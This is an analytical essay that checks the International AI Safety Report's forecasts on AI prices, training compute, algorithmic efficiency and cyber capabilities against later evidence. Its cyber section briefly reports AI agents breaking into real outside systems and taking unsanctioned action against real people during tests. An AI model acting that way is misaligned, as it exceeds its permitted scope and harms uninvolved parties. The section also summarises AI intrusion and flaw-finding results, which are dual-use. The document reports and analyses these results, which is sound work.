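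The cost of reaching a fixed score falls for the same reasons, and also when a new model needs fewer tokens to reach it. The cost per task at the frontier can rise at the same time, because the best models are often larger and reason for longer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, reasoning models can produce orders of magnitude more tokens than models that answer directly. In its 151 test runs, the extra tokens were better value on problems that need a sequence of inferences than on questions that mostly test recall.

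### Checking the January example

Epoch AI's data support the example in the January edition. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022, and a year later a newer version with a similar score cost 75 cents. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so these prices are about $27 and $1 per million words. Most of the fall came in March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the earlier price.

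A 25-fold fall is about 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the example is weaker than the claim it illustrates. Prices over a longer period support the claim better. By October 2024, a small Google model that beat GPT-3.5's score on MMLU cost 7 cents per million tokens, a 286-fold drop from GPT-3.5's price less than two years earlier. The price of matching GPT-3 had fallen more than 850-fold in three years. These prices were public before the edition's evidence cutoff in December 2024, so Bengio could have made a better case by continuing the example past 2023.

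Much of the price drop had already happened when the interim report came out in May 2024. That March, matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU cost 50 cents per million tokens, a fortieth of the original price. The drop was visible in the companies' public price lists, although Epoch AI did not publish its estimate of the trend until 2025.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 nine days before the January edition came out. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, which scored similarly on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so any company with enough hardware could offer R1 and compete on price.

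Prices for ordinary models had already been falling this way. A month earlier, DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, had matched a six-month-old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions at 48 cents per million tokens, compared with Claude's $6. With R1, prices fell for reasoning models too. R1's answers still cost more than V3's because they were long. The Chair's note was right that longer reasoning and cheaper tokens push costs in opposite directions.

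*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that in November 2025 open-weight models provided most of the best low- and mid-priced options on the science test GPQA Diamond. Most of the highest scores came from closed models.

### How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

For its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI took record-setting scores on six benchmarks. For each score, it kept each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from January 2024 onwards raised the median to 200-fold.

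These figures are rough, because Epoch AI needed only four prices to fit a line. They also depend heavily on the choice of test. Between March 2023 and March 2024, the price of matching the original GPT-4 fell 75-fold on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. On MMLU, where it had scored 86%, the price fell only 2.5-fold.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their price per token would have made them look cheaper than they are. Gundlach and colleagues solved this by multiplying each model's prices by the tokens it used, which gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics and programming fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute this figure being lower than Epoch AI's to the change of method, the later period and having many more models per benchmark. The cost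 fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in prices. They looked at open-weight models, whose providers compete closely and so should charge prices near their costs. After dividing out hardware improvements, they found that prices for these models still fell threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense. Including hardware improvements of 30% a year brings the fall to about fourfold, and competition would explain most of the rest of the overall decline.

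Epoch AI's newer estimate also counts the cost of answering questions. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, followed the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. Over four quarters, that compounds to

(1 / 0.53)⁴ ≈ 13-fold a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price of running AI models fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. They calculate that the price of DNA sequencing, one of the fastest-falling in their comparison, fell only a quarter as fast.

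The rate of decline also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the cost falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. It uses list prices for 3,208 models to build the kind of price index that economists use for computers, adjusted for the models' quality. The adjusted price per token fell about 1.7-fold a year in the November 2026 version of the paper and about 2.1-fold a year in the September version.

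| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu, November version | Price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |

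Much of the disagreement between Roodman's figure and Zhu's index arises because they measure different things. Roodman's figure applies to a buyer who needs a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including those that are poor value.

Both methods rely on benchmarks, which is a weakness if developers have trained models on the answers. In the September version, Zhu removed the benchmarks that showed signs of this. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price changed by a factor of about 1.6.

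List prices can also differ from what companies spend and what customers pay. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Epoch AI considered shrinking profit margins as an explanation in its 2025 study but found no clear evidence for it. Zhu points out that large customers get growing discounts that list prices leave out, so the prices they pay have fallen faster than list prices. Neither effect is likely to account for a 13-fold fall every year.

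### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, it cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The rounded prices give a 750-fold fall, and Roodman and Bye's own figure is 725-fold. Over 18 months, that is

725^(12/18) ≈ 81-fold a year,

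and slightly more for the actual, shorter period. This is about six times the average rate.

Costs fall fastest when a score is new, which is when the example starts, but this explains only part of the difference. If the rate slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the cost would fall roughly 100- to 140-fold in the first 18 months. The remaining factor of five or more probably comes from an expensive starting model or an unusually cheap final one. The first model, which Roodman and Bye call o3, was probably the smaller o3-mini, because Epoch AI's own table dates o3 to April 2025.

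A single comparison over a short period can give a very misleading picture of how fast costs are falling. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 15% of the cost per task. If costs kept falling nearly sevenfold every two months, they would fall almost 90,000-fold in a year, far more than any estimate supports.

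The comparison shows that leading companies quickly undercut their own best models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) sees this as one reason open models threaten those companies less than people think.

### What users of the best models pay

Costs have mostly risen for customers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. o3's larger run on ARC-AGI was an extreme case, costing thousands of dollars per puzzle.

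Longer answers can cancel out the savings from cheaper tokens. The length of reasoning models' outputs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *OckBench* (2025). If the price per token falls by a factor of 1.7 over the same year, an answer costs about three times as much. This is only an illustration, because the two figures cover different models, but the result is at the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

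Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen across the market as a whole. Zhu's source, Artificial Analysis, first published figures for tokens used per task in mid-2026, so the evidence covers a short period. These figures also leave out part of the cost of real work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, checking and the person who approves the result.

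Total spending has grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These totals don't show whether each user costs more to serve, because they cover more than inference and the number of users has also risen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for spending per user.

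### Omission, then an accurate account

The interim report's capabilities chapter omitted the fall in prices, and a minister who read only about OpenAI's daily bill would have had little reason to expect it. The fall matters for policy because the price of a given level of performance helps determine how many people can use an ability. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are already a year or less behind the frontier.

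The January edition described the trend correctly.

| Statement | True when published? | Time to overturning | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for inference is growing (interim report) | Yes | Still true after 30 months | None, but the chapter omitted falling prices |
| Prices have fallen by orders of magnitude (January 2025 edition) | Yes | Still true after 22 months for a fixed score | The example understated the fall, because it stopped in 2023 |
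| Inference scaling makes models more expensive to use (Chair's note) | Yes | Still true after 22 months for the best models | None |
| Researchers are lowering these costs (Chair's note) | Yes | Still true after 22 months | None |

The Chair's note gave a better warning of change than the general caveats elsewhere in the edition. Bengio named the force that would push costs up and the one that would push them down, and both turned out to matter. The note did not estimate how strong either would be, so a government could not have used it to budget for AI or to predict when an expensive ability would become cheap.

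## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency by the end of 2026

Part of the fall in prices came from better training methods. The reports' clearest numerical forecasts are of how efficient these methods would become and how much computing power developers would use by the end of 2026. The interim report projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would by then train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models of 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. The January 2025 edition put the increase in compute at "roughly 100x" and the gain in efficiency at "roughly a 27x total improvement".

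### Rebuilding the figures

The interim report doesn't show its working, but the growth rates in its section 2.3.1 reproduce most of the result. Training compute had been growing 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.5- to 3-fold. About 2.7 years remained until the end of 2026, so

compute: 4^2.7 ≈ 42-fold

efficiency: 1.5^2.7 ≈ 3-fold, up to 3^2.7 ≈ 19-fold.

At that rate, compute would take longer, 3.3 years, to reach the upper figure of 100-fold growth. The starting point is unclear. In the executive summary it is the largest models "published in 2023", while in section 2.4 it is those "currently published", meaning in May 2024. Compute would grow 180-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2026, so 100-fold was not an excessive upper limit.

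Bengio based the January edition's estimate on a finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, which the edition rounded to 3-fold and compounded to 27-fold over three years. Without the rounding, the three-year gain is 23-fold. The edition no longer included the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, although it noted "higher uncertainty" beside the new figure.

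Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. This is how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result. The interim report's ranges imply 120 to 2,000 times the effective compute of 2023. The January edition's figures imply 2,700 times, which is above that range.

### From multiples to operations

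OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Outside estimates are usually about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, are higher. The interim report names Inflection-2 as the largest model with publicly reported training compute.

| Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | 40-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
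| Inflection-2 | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Gemini Ultra | About 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

According to the interim report, estimates of undisclosed training compute, such as GPT-4's, could be wrong by a factor of five. A training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 20 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, but the true multiple could be between 4 and 100.

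Developers could have built models this large. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40% of that speed for four months, each chip contributes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run using 40 times GPT-4's compute would therefore need about 190,000 chips, and one using 100 times would need about 480,000. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre opened in August 2024 with about 100,000, and according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the largest single site's computing capacity has since doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would have passed the equivalent of 480,000 H100s around the end of 2025, a year before the deadline.

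### What developers used

The public evidence on actual training runs is thin. The 2026 edition gives only a minimum for the largest models, over 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about five times GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's. Fourfold growth each year from GPT-4's release would have led to almost exactly that amount, so at least one developer seems to have kept to the trend until mid-2025.

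In March 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 still used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

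The word "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later reinforcement learning stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0, or 15 times GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic has postponed a larger run to January 2027 as one of its voluntary steps to slow frontier development. Nesov guesses that this run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 75 times GPT-4's compute. If so, Anthropic would reach the projected range just after the deadline.

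These guesses are uncertain, since Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ and cut that roughly fourfold after Kaplan's disclosure. Even a disclosed figure depends on what the developer counts. Developers can train in 8-bit instead of 16-bit formats, which makes each operation faster but less precise. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that the initial training on text, or *pretraining*, once made up 90–99% of the total. Developers now also use compute to generate training data and to train small models to imitate large ones. Official counts often leave this out, so a small model can appear to have needed little compute when the large model it imitates wasn't counted.

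One reason for the smaller runs was probably that extra size had brought disappointing gains. In December 2024, just as the evidence for the January edition closed, Understanding AI pointed out that OpenAI had not released its large model Orion and that Anthropic had not released Claude 3.5 Opus, although some customers would have paid a high price for much better performance. In section 1.3.2, Bengio wrote that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown of the scaling laws, "despite ongoing news reports". These laws describe how performance improves with compute, and they can hold even when the next improvement costs more than it is worth. Bengio did say in section 1.3.1 that the economic returns might not justify the expense.

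### What "efficiency" holds fixed

Algorithmic efficiency compares the compute that older and newer methods need to reach the same performance, so every estimate depends on how performance is measured. The January figure relies on an estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. That estimate is based on how well models predict text, and it excludes improvements that developers make after pretraining.

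Even this narrow measure has no single value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that pretraining efficiency had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes part of the gap to the replacement of an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which produced a huge gain that grows with model size. An innovation can therefore improve efficiency far more in a flagship model than in a small experiment. The January edition made a similar point in section 1.3.4, but its 27-fold projection does not account for it.

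Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use broader evidence. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so no single test can track AI for long. Ho and colleagues link many tests through the models that took more than one of them, which puts the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty on one scale. Comparing these scores with training compute gives an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. Over the interim report's period, that compounds to

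6^2.7 ≈ 126-fold,

more than six times the top of its range. The measure includes gains from reinforcement learning and other later training, because these raise benchmark scores too.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. It finds that the least training compute needed to reach a given level on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This rate reflects how quickly followers can reproduce an ability that a leading developer has already demonstrated, often with help from the leader's outputs. It can't fairly replace the 3-fold rate in the reports' calculation because it doesn't measure how much the leader's own methods improved.

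| Measure | What stays fixed | Gains after pretraining | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate used in the January edition | Accuracy at predicting text | Left out | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Score on many linked benchmarks | Included | About 6-fold |
| Catch-up estimate | Score on an index, using the cheapest model to train | Included | 16- to 60-fold |

The interim report's figure is for the efficiency of "training methods", which could include the later stages of training. If it does, the sixfold rate is the fairest test, and the projection was much too low. But the January edition uses the term "pre-training efficiency", which suggests that the figure covers only pretraining. In that case, testing the projection requires evidence about pretraining alone.

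### OpenAI's loss curve

Such evidence appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of *pretraining loss*. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should adopt this measure as a common yardstick. It is the logarithmic score for forecasts, applied to a model's predictions of text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

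Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 of its models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the second rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the previous three to four years together.

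Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that before its later fall, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability.

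A fall in loss cannot simply be read as a gain in efficiency, because more compute also lowers it. The usual scaling law has the form

loss = E + A / Cᵇ,

where C is training compute, A and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and E is the floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Suppose the part above the floor halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Lowering that part from 0.4 to 0.3 then takes about 7 times the compute, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 100 times. Without knowing the floor, nobody can convert OpenAI's curve into a multiple of effective compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki acknowledged this problem, along with the difficulty of comparing companies.

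The acceleration is remarkable because, under the law, equal increases in effective compute should bring smaller improvements as loss approaches its floor. Unless the measurement is wrong, effective compute must have grown much faster than before. Mowshowitz reports worries about the small sample of test text and about a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, but doubts that such problems explain the shape of the curve.

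*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an explanation for the steep part of the curve that doesn't require a sudden burst of invention. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. This let it benefit from two years of ordinary research all at once and start using computing power it already had available. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects both better methods and larger training runs, and is partly a catch-up that won't repeat. OpenAI's training compute would also have risen sharply in 2026, just as the compute forecast came due.

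### Too high on one input, too low on the other

It is tempting to conclude that the reports overestimated compute and underestimated efficiency. Kaplan's account points this way, since it credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The numbers also fit. If Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is right and efficiency grew sixfold a year, effective compute rose about

15 × 126 ≈ 1,900-fold,

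which is inside the 120- to 2,000-fold range that the interim report implied. A model at Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP comes out at about 630-fold, also inside it. The interim report may therefore have been roughly right about the product while misjudging both factors.

But the two errors are related. Researchers estimate efficiency by comparing a model's performance with its training compute, so overestimating the compute makes the methods look less efficient. If outsiders had overestimated the compute of recent models fourfold, as Nesov did for Opus 4, correcting the error would raise the estimated efficiency gain over a 2.7-year period from sixfold to tenfold a year. The product of compute and efficiency is easier to estimate than either factor, because performance is public and compute mostly is not.

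The evidence for this conclusion is stronger on efficiency than on compute. The benchmark-based rate is twice the January edition's, and companies made much better models with far less than 100 times the compute. For compute, the interim report said only that "some" models would reach the range, so a single large run at OpenAI, Google or xAI could prove it right. No confirmed run had reached 40 times GPT-4's training compute by 5 December 2026, though a secret one may have.

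### AI's part in AI research

Efficiency could rise faster still if AI does more of the research. In section 1.3, the January edition stated that developers widely used AI to write software, design chips and prepare training data, and that the effect on the pace of progress "has received little study". The second statement was fair, because the closest study it cited compared agents with engineers on separate research tasks, which does not measure how fast a whole company's research progresses.

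By 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* repeats the figure. Anthropic's essay also claims that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls far short in choosing which goals to pursue.

A share of code is a poor guide to speed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. In a simple model where AI speeds up a share s of the work and leaves the rest unchanged,

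overall speed = 1 / (1 − s + s/1.6).

A share of 44% gives an overall speedup of 1.2 times. Even instant engineering would raise it only to about 1.8 times, because the other 56% would take as long as before. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, but the model shows how an AI that writes most of the code could still have only a modest effect.

Researchers have begun to measure AI's effect on AI research directly, but most of this work is not public, and outsiders cannot check the most important part of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs and how the company divides its compute, and gives a first snapshot of both. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside in October 2026 and was able to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence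 METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

### The projections at the deadline

| Statement | True when published? | Time to overturning | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 100 times the compute by the end of 2026, if trends continue (interim report) | Followed from the trend | Unsettled; no confirmed run has reached it | Probably too high |
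| Roughly 100 times the compute (January 2025 edition) | Followed from the trend | Unsettled, on the same evidence | Probably too high |
| Methods 3 to 20 times more efficient (interim report) | Matched the estimates of the time | About 20 months, at Ho and colleagues' rate | Too low |
| Roughly 27 times more efficient (January 2025 edition) | Yes for predicting text; doubtful for wider performance | About 11 months on benchmarks; unsettled for pretraining alone | Too low on benchmarks |
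| AI's effect on AI research "has received little study" (January 2025 edition) | Yes | About 21 months, after METR's assessment | None |

Both editions warned that shortages of data, chips, money and electricity could limit the forecast growth in compute, but these were mostly the wrong obstacles. The chips arrived, and Anthropic's runs seem to have been held back by better methods and, for its next large model, a deliberate delay. The interim report found no sign that efficiency gains were slowing but warned of possible diminishing returns, the opposite of what happened.

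In the January edition, Bengio gave a more useful warning that the rate of algorithmic progress was highly uncertain and mattered for policies that rely on monitoring training compute. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, had set its reporting threshold for general models at 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below it.

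## Cybersecurity: from basic tasks to unknown flaws

An AI that can write and repair software can also look for the mistakes that let attackers break into it. The interim report states its main judgement on this in two ways. In the executive summary, Bengio wrote that there was "not yet any substantial evidence" that AI "can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks". Section 4.1.3 limits this judgement to tasks "which could tip the balance" towards attackers.

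The clause makes the judgement harder to refute. Proof that AI can do sophisticated security work is enough to refute the short version. Refuting the long version also requires evidence that this work could leave attackers better off relative to defenders, which is much harder to find. The summary gave only the short version, which soon went out of date.

### A hurried reader and a careful one

In "no substantial evidence yet", "substantial" allows for some evidence and "yet" allows for change, while "sophisticated" leaves out simple attacks. The strength of the finding also depends on how hard researchers had looked. A hurried reader would probably miss these limits and conclude that AI could not do the work and that the problem could wait.

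That matters because a weak search says little when it finds nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has some ability, and the published studies then find no sign of it. If m is the chance that such studies would miss a real ability, and they never report one that isn't there, the reader's new estimate should be

0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7).

The estimate falls to about 8% if the studies are thorough and miss only 20% of real abilities, but only to about 26% if they are weak and miss 80%.

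In section 4.1.3 of the interim report, Bengio wrote that models appeared unable to carry out multi-step tasks that need longer planning, "despite consistent research efforts". The similar-sounding judgement on biological weapons relied on "limited studies", so it deserved less weight. But even consistent effort can miss an ability. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) argues that some earlier tests had dramatically underestimated what AI could do in cybersecurity.

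Later evidence suggests that the interim report was right about the models of its time. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the best models in 2023 succeeded at apprentice-level security tasks less than 9% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, released two months before the interim report, scored 10% on Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level security exercises.

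### Planted flaws and real ones

The first sign of change came three months after publication, in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams in its AI Cyber Challenge built systems that combined language models with conventional security tools. The systems had to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many there were to find.

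According to DARPA (2024), the systems in the August 2024 semifinal together found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and repaired 15. They also found a real bug in SQLite, a widely used database program. This was good evidence that AI could automate part of the work, though the systems missed most of the planted flaws.

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio raised the assessment to "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks". He also reported that people had used Google's Big Sleep system to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, but did not explain how much the AI had done alone. Without guidance, models still failed every security challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had broken into a real network by itself.

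*SoK* (2026), an analysis of DARPA's contest, calls it the largest so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, while companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

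Finding and repairing unknown flaws in large programs is sophisticated work by any ordinary standard. The competition final therefore overturned the short version of the interim report's judgement, almost 15 months after the report was published. Conventional tools did part of the work, which a stricter scorer might count against the result, but human experts use such tools too.

### One result made from two contests

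The 2026 edition mistakenly merged two competitions when describing this progress. Bengio and colleagues wrote in its key information on cyberattacks that an AI agent had found 77% of the flaws in a "premier" competition, which placed it in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams.

The 77% comes from DARPA's final, where AI systems found 54 planted flaws. DARPA first announced that it had planted 70, which gives 77%, but later corrected the total to 63. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into one of the seven systems, also makes clear that all seven together found the 54 flaws. The mistake began earlier, in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which credited the 77% to "one AI system".

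The top 5% ranking comes from AI vs. Humans, a contest with 400 teams and an AI track that Petrov and Volkov hosted. The press release on PR Newswire for the 2026 edition mentions only this ranking, so it does not contain the error.

A ranking in the top 5% also depends on who entered. Petrov and Volkov concluded that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that take a typical human contestant up to an hour. The 2026 edition describes another AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional-level one.

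### Attacks with many steps

The report's statement that AI could not carry out multi-step tasks remained true for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where reaching the goal takes a long series of steps. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulation from start to finish, as reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to solve one of AISI's simulations.

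A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results overturn the interim statement just under 24 months after its publication, because the statement was about carrying out multi-step tasks and did not mention defended targets. But they don't show that the models could successfully attack a well-protected company. The networks were small and had no active defenders, AISI gave the models their initial access, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

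In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then also exceeded the new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

During cyber tests in 2026, models also broke into real outside systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

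### PHP and HAWK

In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget reported in December 2026 that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

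In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in a cryptographic scheme called HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

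Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no user was exposed.

Less than six months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI lacked "the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption". The HAWK result does not strictly refute this, because HAWK produces signatures rather than encrypting messages, and finding a weakness in a design is different from carrying out the calculations that exploit it. But anyone who took the sentence to mean that cryptography was safe from AI would have been wrong by the summer.

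### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

The PHP and HAWK cases show that AI can do sophisticated security work, at least alongside experts. But defenders learned of both problems in time to act, so neither case is good evidence that attackers have gained the advantage.

In the January edition, Bengio wrote that AI would be likely to favour attackers if it automated tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defences, or if attackers got the best AI while some defenders went without it. The first condition does not hold for finding flaws, because attackers and defenders can both use AI to find them. In DARPA's contest, the systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found, taking 45 minutes per repair on average.

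The second condition is more worrying. Hospitals and small companies often cannot afford advanced defences or replace old systems quickly, and a fix protects only those who install it. Attackers can also use models with downloadable weights, which no provider can monitor. AISI found that the gap between these models and the best ones on cyber tasks had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but this comparison does not cover the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

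Direct evidence shows that attackers benefit from AI. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a real intrusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted, with 95–100% confidence, that AI would make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027. That could happen even if defenders gained more from AI than attackers did.

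Attack counts do not settle the question either. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year, but Bengio and colleagues thought AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Reported attacks can also rise because defenders get better at detecting them.

The theoretical arguments point both ways. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to repair them all. But most attacks take several steps, and each is a chance for the defender to notice. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 5% risk of detection, an attacker would get through unnoticed with probability

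0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or about one time in five. A model that finishes 60% of attempts on an undefended network could therefore do much worse on a defended one. The real detection rate might be far lower than 5%, especially if AI also gets better at avoiding notice.

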